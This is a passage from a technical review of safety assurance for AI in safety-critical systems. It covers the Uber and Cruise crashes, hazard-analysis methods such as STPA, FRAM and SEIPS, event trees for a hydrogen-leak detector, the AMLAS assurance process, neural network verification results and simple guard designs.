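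| Staffing | Two operators are on duty every night | Rosters compared with door-badge records |
| Reporting without blame | Staff report near misses | Their reports compared with the alarm log |

Uber made several such changes after the crash. It set up a separate safety department under an experienced manager and let any employee request a halt to testing. It also went back to two operators per car. A new camera in each car sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. The NTSB judged that the changes began to address the deficiencies.

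A count of violations is of little use unless the company also records how many checks it made. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy, but it kept records only of the checks that found a violation. The 18 cases therefore can't show whether phone use was rare or common. Random checks would have taken little work for Uber's 16 supervisors in Tempe. If operators used their phones on 5% of trips, a random sample of 59 recordings would have a 95% chance of including at least one such trip.

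Supplier duties should cover people as well as equipment. At Cruise, contractors worked both at the accident scene and in the remote assistance centre. The company did not interview the remote operators for more than a week. Its notes record that one of them had seen and heard the bumps, though Quinn Emanuel could not verify this account. Quinn Emanuel recommended using employees to investigate accidents, but a contract could also require outside staff to report what they see and the company to ask them.

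Reporting without blame is difficult when somebody has died. Prosecutors charged Uber's safety driver with negligent homicide. Kroll and colleagues call her a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for a person who takes the blame when a larger system fails. The NTSB does not assign blame, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil lawsuits for damages, which gives witnesses more reason to be frank. But the driver told its investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, and the tablet's data contradicted her. A company can reasonably exclude deliberate violations, such as watching television, from its no-blame policy, but it also needs records that do not depend on anyone's honesty.

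### Culture and paperwork

Safety culture is hard to measure, and assessments of it can easily turn into paperwork. Uber applied its drug-testing policy only sporadically. Cruise had a playbook for serious incidents, but one employee told Quinn Emanuel that staff had abandoned it because it required too much manual work. An auditor who read only the documents might have approved both companies. Kroll and colleagues note that little research has examined whether documenting AI systems makes them safer. They also cite experiments in which assigned devil's advocates had limited effect when the others saw the role as a formality.

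Indicators can also become less useful when managers reward good results. If a plant pays a bonus for having few near misses, the easiest way to earn it is to stop reporting them. Assessors should therefore look for decisions that put safety ahead of profit, such as delaying a launch or not penalising an operator for a shutdown that proved unnecessary. A company can stage these decisions too, but that is more expensive than writing a policy.

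Nobody has established how much an independent safety department reduces the accident rate, so engineers cannot include its effect in a failure calculation. Organisational evidence is more useful for checking the assumptions already in the calculation. For example, if maintenance records show that technicians skipped last year's tests of the gas shutdown system because they were short of staff, engineers can recalculate whether the system still meets SIL 2.

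## How can hazards from the interaction of people, technology and organisations be found and rated?

Neither Uber's test car nor Cruise's taxi had a broken part when it hit a pedestrian, so a list of the ways parts can break would have done little to predict either accident. Yet the most established hazard analysis methods produce such lists. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) lists the ways each component can fail. In fault tree analysis, engineers start from an unwanted event and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. For example, an explosion in the turbine hall requires a leak, a spark and a failed shutdown, and the shutdown fails if the detectors, the controller or the valves fail.

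### Why failure-based methods miss unsafe interactions

Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, trace the weakness to the way these methods divide a system into parts. Studying the parts separately works if each behaves the same alone as in the whole system, there are no feedback loops, and engineers can examine interactions two at a time. To calculate a probability, engineers must also treat failures as random, an assumption that fits corroding detectors better than software or people. Older electromechanical equipment met these conditions well enough, but systems that depend on software often do not.

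In the most likely account of the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a space probe, every part worked as designed. Sensors in the legs were meant to signal touchdown so that the software could switch off the descent engines, but unfolding the legs shook the sensors and produced false signals. Engineers expected this, but nobody put it in the software requirements, perhaps because the software was not due to be running at that point. The programmers had started it early to spread the load on the processor. The software treated the false signals as a touchdown and switched off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

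People can be part of such an interaction too. At the University of Graz, the pedals of a flight simulator kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. The simulator did not reproduce the slight dip of the nose when an aircraft comes to a stop, so pilots braked longer and harder than necessary. The better solution was to correct the software, but an engineer who looked only at the pedals would have ordered stronger ones.

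Many analysts put events such as "operator ignores the alarm" into fault trees, but the method offers little help in working out why an operator would ignore it or which decisions elsewhere made that likely. As a result, the tree contains mostly what the analyst already suspected.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)

Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as a control problem. Analysts look for ways the people, machines and organisations that control a process could fail to keep it within safe limits, even if nothing breaks.

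In *The Missing Variable*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) describe a system for refuelling ships with liquid hydrogen, in which an AI predicts whether leaking hydrogen will reach a flammable concentration in 200 seconds. If so, it warns the control-room staff, who can act before that happens. If they do not, an automatic emergency shutdown starts when the gas reaches that concentration. Avoiding this shutdown saves money. Flehmig and colleagues did not carry out an STPA of the system, but a short one might go as follows.

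The analysts begin with the losses that the people concerned want to prevent. Here these are death or injury, damage to the ship or the terminal, and a ship that leaves without fuel. They then list the hazards that could lead to those losses:

- hydrogen outside the pipes reaches a flammable concentration, which can lead to all three losses;
- people come into contact with liquid hydrogen or with pipes at its temperature, which can injure them;
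- refuelling stops without need, which can leave the ship without fuel.

"The AI misses a leak" is a possible cause of a hazard, so it does not belong on this list. Leveson and Thomas warn that naming causes this early makes analysts overlook others, and advise listing at most about seven to ten hazards. Inverting each hazard gives a constraint, such as "hydrogen outside the pipes must stay below a flammable concentration", which does not yet specify a solution. Dobbe reasons similarly about a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, in which neither the driver nor the car's driving automation braked for a truck crossing the highway. One constraint he suggests is to allow the automation only where errors in its vision system cannot create a hazard.

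Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls the process. Commands point down and feedback points up. The table lists the main entries for the hydrogen system.

| Controller | Commands | Feedback | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating company | Sets staffing, training and the rules for stopping | Incident reports, notices from the AI's supplier | Whether staff can handle the warnings |
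| Control-room staff | Start, slow or stop the transfer | AI warnings, pressure readings, calls from the ship | Whether hydrogen is leaking and whether the AI is working |
| Automatic shutdown | Closes the valves | Gas detectors | Whether the gas has reached the limit |

The AI's warning counts as feedback, because the AI has no authority over the staff. If the company later lets the AI close the valves itself, the AI becomes a controller and needs its own row. The diagram can also extend upwards to the supplier. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which examines how easily analysts can apply STPA to AI systems, counts the development team, the model and the user as parts of a system.

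Comparing the last two columns reveals a gap. The staff need to know whether the AI is working, but none of their feedback shows this. The AI is silent both when nothing is leaking and when it has missed a leak. Dobbe gives four conditions that analysts can use to check for such gaps. A controller needs a goal, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it, and a model of how it behaves. A person who works with an AI also needs a model of how the AI behaves. In this system, the staff have a goal and a stop button but cannot observe everything they need to.

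In the third step, the analysts ask when each command would be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways a command can be unsafe, shown here for the staff's command to stop the transfer.

| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | Staff do not stop the transfer while hydrogen is leaking |
| Somebody gives it | Staff stop the transfer when nothing is leaking |
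| It comes too early, too late or out of order | Staff stop the transfer after the gas has reached a flammable concentration |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | Staff lift the stop before anyone has repaired the leak |

Each entry has to state the actual conditions, not what the staff believe about them, because mistaken beliefs are causes and are identified later in the analysis. An entry stays in the table even if a safeguard exists. The automatic shutdown might catch a leak that the staff missed, but STPA is a worst-case analysis, and the designers would want the staff to stop the leak anyway. Leveson and Thomas call the four categories "provably complete", but analysts can still fail to think of the conditions that make a command unsafe.

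The same questions apply to managers. For example, the company might approve a new version of the AI when staff have trained only on the old one.

The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe command might occur or why a safe one might have no effect. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) traces a crash like the Mars Polar Lander's to false feedback, which led to a wrong model of the situation and then to an unsafe command. The hydrogen system could have similar scenarios.

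- Strong wind carries the leaking gas past the sensors. The AI gives no warning, and the staff conclude that nothing is leaking. They therefore need a display that indicates when the wind is outside the range in which the developers tested the AI, and a routine for checking the pressure themselves.
- Managers have asked staff to justify every unnecessary stop. When a warning comes, the operator waits for a second sign, and the 200 seconds run out. The company therefore needs a rule that nobody has to justify a precautionary stop.
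- The operator gives the order to stop, but the ship's crew controls one of the valves and misunderstands the message. The two crews therefore need an agreed signal, or one button that closes both valves.

No component fails in any of these scenarios. Each leads to a requirement, and engineers can turn each into a test. But building scenarios is the step that relies most on the analysts' imagination. *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2024) presents a newer method for this step, which researchers had been testing for eight years.

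Leveson and Thomas report that STPA found more causes than older methods in every comparison, though they are not neutral. STPA doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is, so a company that cannot deal with every scenario at once needs another method to set priorities.

### The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM)

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel developed FRAM, which starts from everyday work instead of unsafe commands. Analysts divide the work into functions and describe each function's input, output, preconditions, resources, controls and timing. They then ask how each function normally varies and how the variations could combine.

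For the hydrogen system, one function might be "confirm the warning". Its input is the AI's warning, its output is a decision to stop or continue, and it needs a free operator and a working display. Suppose that staff normally take 10 to 40 seconds to notice a warning, 20 to 60 to check it against other readings and 30 to 80 to call the ship, and that the valves take 20 to 40 seconds to close. The total ranges from 80 to 220 seconds, so the response can exceed the 200 seconds available even when every step takes a normal amount of time. An analyst looking for errors might miss this hazard because it can occur without anyone making one.

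Preston and colleagues reviewed 22 projects and found one that used FRAM, combined with STPA, to develop requirements for making an experimental road vehicle more resilient. Two others used STPA, one for quarrying machinery and one for a collaborative factory robot.

### SEIPS and the Welsh ambulance project

SEIPS, the Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety, models a healthcare workplace as six elements: people, tasks, tools and technology, organisation, physical environment and external environment. Analysts use it to describe how the work is done now and how a new tool might disturb it. It gives less guidance than STPA on what could go wrong, but it helps analysts notice influences unrelated to control.

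The ASSIST project applied SEIPS to an AI for ambulance calls in Wales. Preston and colleagues report that it was the only one of the 22 projects to use a method for understanding the wider work system. The AI, made by the Danish company Corti, monitors live emergency calls and alerts the call handler when it detects signs of a cardiac arrest. Call handlers miss about 25% of cardiac arrests outside hospital, and each minute of delay before defibrillation reduces the chance of survival by about 10%. The team observed the work and interviewed staff. According to the University of York's *ASsuring Safe artificial Intelligence in ambulance Service 999 Triaging (ASSIST)*, it used the interviews to define the AI's operating domain and the safety requirements for the clinical system.

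The project had good reason to look beyond the model. *Information governance as a socio-technical process* (Rees, Holding and Sujan, 2023) reports that the AI recognised cardiac arrests better than call handlers in studies of past calls in Denmark and Sweden. But in a trial with live calls, call handlers did no better overall with the AI's support. The trial was not designed to explain why. Perhaps the alerts came too late or the call handlers did not trust them, but testing the model on recordings could not have shown whether either was true.

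Many of Rees and colleagues' observations fit the elements of SEIPS, though they do not present them as results of it. The people differed from those in the earlier studies, because callers in Wales speak Welsh or a local form of English that the AI might not recognise as well. The external environment also differed, because the earlier studies took place in cities and much of Wales is rural. In rural areas, ambulances have far to travel and may be slow to arrive even if the AI helps the call handler recognise the emergency sooner.

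The greatest obstacle, partly organisational and partly legal, was obtaining the recordings of Welsh emergency calls that the developers needed to adapt and test the AI. Nobody could fully anonymise these, because a voice can identify a person. Asking distressed callers for consent was not feasible, and the consent patients implicitly give for their own care did not appear to cover safety testing. Regulators and advisers offered only informal guidance. Negotiations lasted more than 18 months, and questions about data took up most of the two-year project.

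The ambulance service also found that it lacked the technical knowledge to specify what data the AI needed. To protect privacy, the new plan was to run the AI on the service's own computers. Rees and colleagues saw a risk that this would shift the burden of safety assurance from the developer to the service, neither of which had done such work before. The service had not deployed the AI at the time of the University of York's *More than research*, which considers the project a success because it exposed gaps in the rules on sharing data. That judgement is generous, because the project set out to help detect cardiac arrests. Still, an FMEA of the AI would not have revealed how hard it would be to collect evidence for its safety in Wales.

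### From scenarios to probabilities

In 1981, Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick defined risk as a set of triplets, which Flehmig and colleagues write as

R = {⟨sᵢ, fᵢ, cᵢ⟩}, for i = 1 to n.

Each triplet contains a scenario s (what can go wrong), its likelihood f and its consequences c. The definition deliberately keeps the three separate because multiplying likelihood by consequence and adding up the results could give the same total for a frequent nuisance as for a rare explosion.

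Engineers estimate the likelihood of equipment failures from failure rates, such as those Lundteigen used for the gas shutdown. For human errors, they use human reliability analysis. The analyst starts with a basic probability of error for a type of task and multiplies it by a factor for each condition that makes errors more or less likely. These conditions, called performance shaping factors, include time pressure, stress, training, and the quality of displays and procedures.

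SPAR-H, a method written for the American nuclear regulator, starts with an error probability of 0.01 for diagnosing a situation. It multiplies this by 10 if there is barely enough time and by 2 if the situation is moderately complex, giving 0.2. If the operator also has little experience, another factor of 10 raises the result to 2, but a probability cannot exceed 1. SPAR-H therefore multiplies the odds when three or more conditions are unfavourable. The odds of 1 to 99 become 200 to 99, or a probability of about 0.67. Factors like these rest largely on expert judgement and on experience in plants without AI, so people can easily overestimate their precision.

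Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk*, explain where AI fits into this kind of analysis. Their employer, the Norwegian energy company Equinor, manages major accident risk through safety barriers, which are equipment and tasks that prevent an accident or limit its effects. An AI that shuts down equipment by itself is a technical barrier. An AI that monitors the condition of other barriers affects how well those barriers work. An AI that supports operators is a performance shaping factor for their tasks, as the hydrogen warning would be. It can improve the operators' performance, or worsen it through over-reliance, distrust, loss of skill or confusion about who is responsible. The paper does not attach probabilities to these effects.

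The hydrogen warning also changes the operator's task. An operator who gets a warning has to believe it and respond, while one who gets no warning has to notice a leak unaided, even though the AI's silence suggests there isn't one. An analyst should therefore estimate a separate error probability for each task instead of applying one factor to both.

### An event tree for a hydrogen leak

An event tree starts with an event and branches at each point where something can go right or wrong. Flehmig and colleagues draw one for the hydrogen system but put no numbers on it. For illustration, suppose the AI misses 10% of leaks, staff miss half of those, and staff ignore 5% of the warnings they get. A leak goes unhandled if both the AI and the staff miss it (0.10 × 0.50 = 5% of leaks) or if the staff ignore a warning (0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5%). In total, 9.5% of leaks go unhandled.

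The company then adds a monitor that checks the AI and its input data, which halves the AI's misses. The table compares the result if staff behave as before with the result if they come to rely on the absence of a warning and also ignore more of the warnings they get.

| | No monitor | Monitor, same behaviour | Monitor, changed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI misses the leak | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Staff miss what the AI misses | 50% | 50% | 90% |
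| Staff ignore a warning | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Unhandled because both missed it | 5% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Unhandled because staff ignored the warning | 4.5% | 4.75% | 9.5% |
| **All unhandled leaks** | **9.5%** | **7.25%** | **14%** |

The monitor works equally well in both cases, but in the last column it leaves the company worse off than before. Flehmig and colleagues suggest how this might happen. If nobody explains the monitor well to operators, or it contradicts the AI or their experience, their work becomes more complex and they may not know which source to trust. Complacency could account for the extra misses.

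Ignored warnings matter more in this example than leaks the AI misses, because the AI now gives a warning for 95% of leaks. If staff still catch half of the leaks the AI misses, the monitor's benefit disappears once they ignore about 7.4% of warnings instead of 5%. If they still ignore only 5% of warnings, they would have to miss 95% of the leaks the AI misses to cancel the benefit. The company should therefore watch especially for false alarms from the monitor, which could teach staff to ignore it.

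An unhandled leak is not yet an accident, because the automatic shutdown remains. Suppose that the shutdown fails once in 200 demands. The triplets for one leak without the monitor are then

- staff handle the leak in time, 90.5%, a short delay;
- staff do not handle it but the shutdown works, 9.45%, a longer and more expensive interruption;
- staff do not handle it and the shutdown fails, 0.048%, a flammable cloud and possibly an explosion.

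With the monitor, the last figure falls to 0.036% if the staff behave as before and rises to 0.07% if their behaviour changes as in the table. These figures hold only if the shutdown fails independently of the AI. If both use the same gas sensors, both could fail to detect a leak that the sensors miss.

### The alignment factor

Flehmig and colleagues object that the usual risk formula has no term for how well people, technology and organisation fit together. In December 2025, they proposed adding one:

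R = STA × {⟨sᵢ, fᵢ, cᵢ⟩}.

STA stands for socio-technical alignment and can take any value above 0 up to 2. A value below 1 means good alignment, which reduces the risk, and a value above 1 means misalignment, which increases it. At exactly 1 it has no effect. The factor combines three scores:

STA = f(STA_tech, STA_human, STA_org).

The technical score reflects how transparent the AI is about its task, workings and limits. The human score covers the operators' competence, knowledge and trust, and the organisational score covers safety culture and training. All three must be good for STA to fall below 1. In the hydrogen system, a poorly explained monitor would worsen the technical score and could raise STA, even though the AI misses fewer leaks.

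An analyst who adds a monitor to the event tree could easily forget to reconsider the staff's behaviour, and the proposal addresses this danger. But Flehmig and colleagues do not specify the function f, and the choice can determine whether the risk rises or falls. If the technical and human scores are 0.8 and the organisational score is 1.4, the average is 1.0, which leaves the risk unchanged. The product is about 0.9, which reduces it, and the highest score is 1.4, which increases it by 40%. Of these three options, only the highest score always satisfies the rule that one weak dimension keeps STA from falling below 1. With that choice, though, better staff training would make no difference as long as the organisational score stayed at 1.4.

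It is also unclear what the factor multiplies. Flehmig and colleagues say that the multiplication sign "indicates interaction". If STA is 1.4 and multiplies every likelihood, the probabilities in the hydrogen example add up to 140%. STA could multiply only the likelihoods of harmful scenarios, but then someone has to decide which scenarios are harmful. Multiplying the consequences makes little sense for an explosion, because its size does not depend on the operators' training.

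The upper limit of 2 looks arbitrary as well. In the event tree, the change in the staff's behaviour raises the share of unhandled leaks from 7.25% to 14%, a factor of 1.93, which is just under the limit. If the staff missed everything that the AI missed and ignored 20% of warnings, the share would be 24%, or 3.3 times the original 7.25%. SPAR-H allows a factor of 10 for a single condition. At the lower end, STA can be as close to zero as the analyst likes, so good scores could make almost any risk look acceptable.

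The most serious objection is that STA may count the same effect twice. Flehmig and colleagues say that poor alignment works by changing the probabilities at the branches of the event tree. If the company has measured how often its staff ignore warnings, the result already reflects their training, their trust in the AI and the pressure from managers. Multiplying 14% by 1.93 to get 27% would then count those influences again. The factor would avoid double counting only if every probability in the tree assumed average working conditions, and few measurements come from such conditions. Human reliability analysis, which the paper does not discuss, has the same problem in principle, but it adjusts each task separately, so an analyst can see which conditions each figure already includes.

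A single factor, such as an STA of 1.93, also suggests that there is a problem without showing where it is. The event tree traces 9.5 of the 14 percentage points to ignored warnings, which suggests looking at false alarms and the rules for stopping.

Flehmig and colleagues concede several of these points. They call the variable intentionally simplified and do not know whether to weight its three parts equally. They expect a shortage of data and of people with the expertise to assess the scores. They leave developing and validating the scores to future work. They compared the hydrogen system with and without the monitor only qualitatively, which they say is not enough for formal validation. Their literature review was targeted rather than exhaustive. They also accept that the traditional formula can already include these influences, but only implicitly, so analysts may neglect them.

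For now, the three scores would be more useful as a checklist than as a multiplier. When the company adds a monitor, it could ask whether the staff understand it, whether they have trained with it, and what managers will say about unnecessary stops. A poor answer would be a reason to re-estimate the branch of the tree it affects, preferably by testing it. The monitor stops being worthwhile if staff ignore 7.4% of its warnings. To be 95% confident that they ignore fewer than that, the company would need to see them respond to at least 40 staged warnings in a row.

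## What evidence can be given for the learned component itself?

The example event tree for refuelling ships with liquid hydrogen assumed that the AI misses 10% of leaks. In a real safety case, engineers would need evidence for that figure. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes how to collect such evidence in six stages. The method, from the University of York, mainly suits models that learn from labelled examples before they go into use.

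### AMLAS at a pedestrian crossing

Each stage of AMLAS supports a claim, and together the claims make up the safety case for the component.

| Stage | Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component meets the safety requirements that the system's designers gave it, in a defined environment | Descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component's role, plus the arguments from the later stages |
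| 2. Safety requirements | The requirements for the model are a valid translation of those for the component, and the model meets them | Expert reviews, simulations of a system that obeys the requirements, and the verification results |
| 3. Data | The data are good enough for training and testing | Reasons for the data requirements, a log of how the team collected the data, and checks of the result |
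| 4. Learning | The developers built the model in a suitable way | Their own test results and a log of their decisions |
| 5. Verification | The model meets each requirement on inputs that played no part in its development | Independent tests, mathematical proofs, or both |
| 6. Deployment | The component still meets its requirements inside the system and in operation | Tests of the whole system, a log of expected errors, and the design of the responses to them |

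One example in the guidance is a self-driving car that must detect pedestrians at a crossing. In the scoping stage, the engineers take a requirement from the hazard analysis of the whole car: when the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing, in their correct position. The requirement could be worded the same way for a detector without machine learning. The engineers can make it less demanding if a conventional component backs up the detector. They can also rely on a supervising driver, but must then allow for automation bias.

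Next, the engineers translate this into requirements that they can measure. Hawkins and colleagues give examples of each kind:

- performance: the model finds a pedestrian's position to within 5 pixels in each image, and detects any person in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 93%;
- robustness: it does so across a defined range of lighting and whatever the person's pose;
- data: the images come from all times of day and include sunlight, cloud, rural roads lit by headlights, and urban street lighting.

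If people appear in only 5% of the images, a model that never detects anyone is 95% accurate, so the requirement should set separate limits on misses and false alarms. Someone also has to convert the 5 pixels to a distance on the road. If the image is 1,000 pixels wide and covers a width of 50 metres at the crossing, 5 pixels equal 25 centimetres.

The data must also be relevant, accurate and balanced. For the crossing, this means placing the camera where it will be on the real car and labelling every pedestrian's position by the same rule, even when a parked van half hides them. Complete coverage is seldom possible. An example with 43 road signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction has 16,856 combinations. The team has to find the gaps and explain why they are acceptable. A separate team collects the verification data, tries to make the model fail,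 and keeps the images from the developers so that they can't fit the model to them.

In the learning stage, developers usually train several candidate models. One may perform better at night and another with children, so the log should record why the developers chose the model they did.

In the deployment stage, engineers can compensate for some of the model's errors, for example by taking a majority vote over several images. If the model detects a person in 93% of images and its misses are independent, a vote over five images detects 99.7% of people. But if dark clothing causes the misses, the model may miss the same person in all five images, and voting would not help. Voting also takes time. At ten images a second, five images take about half a second, and a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres in that time.

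*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, reports that the method produces 34 documents and other items. Twelve are argument templates and their completed versions, and only three report tests of the model or the system around it. The rest explain how people developed the model. They can help an assessor find a weak step, but a complete set does not make the model better at detecting pedestrians.

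### Tests and simulations

A statistical test bounds the failure rate only for the mix of conditions tested. AMLAS makes this bound harder to apply because its verification data deliberately include many difficult cases, so the model will probably miss a larger share of pedestrians in the tests than on the road. The team can convert the test rate into a road rate only if it has recorded the conditions of every test case and knows how common those conditions are on the road. Using two test sets may be simpler, with a random one to estimate the failure rate and a difficult one to look for weaknesses.

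Simulation helps with situations that are too dangerous to film, such as a child running in front of a fast car. Engineers can vary the child's speed, clothing and distance thousands of times, but the results depend on how realistic the simulator is. Hawkins and colleagues warn that simulators often model sensor noise poorly, including the reflections that confuse laser sensors, and that a robot can perform very differently in a simulated room and a real one. The team should reproduce some of the scenes on a test track and compare the detector's outputs with those from the simulation. If the outputs agree, the team has some reason to trust the simulator for similar scenes.

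Hawkins and colleagues also suggest a shadow deployment, in which the new system runs in real conditions while an established one stays in control. This exposes the detector to real weather and people without putting those people at risk. It cannot show how people would react to the new system's decisions, because the car never carries them out.

### Formal verification

A test covers one input at a time. Formal verification proves mathematically that a network behaves correctly for every input in a specified region (*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, 2026). Researchers most often study local robustness, the property that a network's output stays the same for all small changes to a given input.

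In the simplified gas camera, for example, each of the 76,800 pixels had a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. The total for one leak was 3, and the output was "gas" for any total above zero. If no pixel changes by more than 0.003, the total can fall by at most 76,800 × 0.01 × 0.003 ≈ 2.3. It therefore stays above zero, and the output is still "gas" for every combination of such changes.

Real networks are harder to analyze because their neurons switch on and off. A typical neuron outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose one neuron receives x and another receives −x, where x is between −1 and 1, and the network adds their outputs. The sum never exceeds 1, because at most one neuron is on at a time. But a tool that bounds each neuron's output separately gets a range of 0 to 1 for each, so it can only show that the sum is at most 2. It can show that the sum is at most 1 by treating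 x ≥ 0 and x < 0 as separate cases.

Each additional neuron can double the number of cases to check. According to *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026), for some networks, any method that always reaches an answer needs time that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Searching for a harmful change is quicker, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists.

An annual competition shows how neural network verification tools have progressed. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of tasks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 11 teams and 30 sets in July 2026. The table gives the 2026 results of the best tool on five sets. A tool settles a question by proving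 the property or by finding an input that violates it.

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Generated images of a vehicle ahead | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Small photographs, 200 classes (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 39 | 22 |
| Smaller photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
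| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The tools once took between seconds and days to answer each collision-avoidance question, and they did not finish all of them. Three tools now answer each question within about two minutes. The tools can also handle networks with tens of millions of parameters if those networks have only a few inputs. For images, where every pixel is an input, they settle most questions about networks with a few million parameters. The organisers of the two photograph tasks removed the easy images, so the tools would do better on ordinary ones. The traffic-sign result is the least reassuring for a car, because the best tool found a violation in 36 of 45 cases and proved none safe.

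A full-size pedestrian detector is harder still to verify. The competition's object-detection task uses images of only 52 by 52 pixels and replaces the main part of a well-known detector with a much smaller network. The competition also includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters, which its proposer added to encourage the development of tools that can handle larger networks.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. In another of the competition's tasks, a network had to withstand brightness changes of 2 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. It classified 84% of its test images correctly, and a tool could prove it robust for 66% of them. For changes of 8 steps, the figures for a similar network were 57% and 35%. Even with these specially trained networks, the best tool settled only 38 of the 60 questions that the organisers chose to be challenging.

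The tools can also be wrong. One of them gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and even the winner gave one. The runner-up gave none, although two developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. A safety case that relies on a proof therefore needs some evidence that the tool is reliable, or a second tool that gives the same answer.

How useful a proof is depends on the property it proves. The collision-avoidance networks have five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft, so a proof about a range of inputs applies to a range of real encounters. For images, Hawkins and colleagues object that a network's tolerance of small pixel changes in one picture is little evidence of how it will perform in rain. Researchers have tried more realistic changes. In one task, the tools settled 99 of 100 questions about slight camera movements, but these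 were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Nobody has a formula that describes every image of a pedestrian, so nobody can yet state "the model detects every pedestrian" in a form that a tool could prove.

### Uncertainty estimates and explanations

Some models also estimate how likely their output is to be right. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) suggests that an emergency braking system should attach such a confidence level to the position and movement of every object around the car. Engineers can check whether these levels are accurate, since about 90% of the detections made with 90% confidence should be correct. But a model that passes this check on familiar data may still give wrong answers with high confidence on unfamiliar data, as the skin cancer algorithms did with diseases absent from their training. A detector also attaches confidence levels only to the objects it reports, so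 it may give no warning about a pedestrian it overlooks.

One team in the verification competition used a related method called conformal prediction. It measures a model's errors on a separate dataset and uses them to set a margin that should contain the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 95%. This method works on larger networks than exact proofs can handle, but its guarantee is only probabilistic and assumes that new data resemble the data used to set the margin.

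Explanation methods are meant to show what an output depends on, for example by highlighting the parts of the image that influenced it most. If the highlighted area is the painted stripes instead of the person, the developers have found a serious fault. A sensible-looking highlight is much weaker evidence, because it may poorly approximate how the model works and may not hold for the next image. Explanations are therefore more useful for finding faults than for supporting a claim that the model is safe.

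A system can also produce an intermediate result that people can check. Hawkins and colleagues describe an AI for eye diseases that draws a map of the retina before making a diagnosis. Experts can judge the mapping step separately by inspecting the maps without seeing the diagnosis.

### The case for simpler guards

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, doubt that evidence about a model can ever be enough for the most critical functions. These functions typically have to fail less than once in a billion demands, and testing cannot demonstrate a rate that low. They think nobody understands a large network well enough to make up for the limits of testing, so they would rely on a guard, a simpler component that stops the model's failures from causing harm.

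A guard can be simple because it does not have to do the model's job. Engineers can protect a nuclear reactor by keeping a few measurements of temperature, pressure, flow and nuclear activity within limits, without observing the core in detail, as Bloomfield and Rushby note in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025). For a car, they suggest an emergency brake with a simple sensor such as radar. It might brake when the distance to an obstacle ahead falls to

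d = vt + v²/2a,

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act, and a the deceleration. At 50 km/h, with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 7 m/s², this distance is 21 metres. A detector that finds the pedestrian at 50 metres has 29 metres in which to slow the car gently. If it misses her, the guard still stops the car, and it does not need to know that the obstacle is a person.

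Engineers can assure such a brake by conventional means, at least for a narrow set of conditions such as forward collisions below a certain speed. But Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that it is crude. It may brake unnecessarily, cause a rear-end collision, or do nothing about hazards from the side. They therefore propose an intermediate layer that uses a different model, a form of layering that engineers call defence in depth. If the main system classifies an object as a cardboard box and would drive over it, the middle layer might treat it as an unknown obstacle and change lanes early, so that the emergency brake isn't needed.

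The calculation depends on how much credit each layer gets. Suppose the main system fails to respond to one pedestrian in 100, the middle layer handles nine in ten of those failures, and the emergency brake fails once in 1,000 demands. If the layers fail independently, the car fails to respond to one pedestrian in a million. The strictest version of the argument gives no credit to the two learned layers, the main system and the middle layer, and so supports a figure of only one in 1,000.

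### When the guard shares the model's perception

A guard is of little use if it fails for the same reason as the model. Many designs check the car's planned movements against its internal map of the surroundings. If the perception system has left a pedestrian off the map, a plan that would hit the pedestrian can pass the check. Bloomfield and Rushby see this as the central difficulty. The radar brake avoids it only by reacting to anything in the car's path. A guard that protects people about to step off the pavement would have to distinguish them from lamp posts, which would probably require machine learning.

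The crash in Tempe shows why a separate path from sensor to brakes matters. Uber's software kept discarding the pedestrian's earlier positions. The Volvo's own emergency braking would probably have avoided the collision, but Uber had disabled it.

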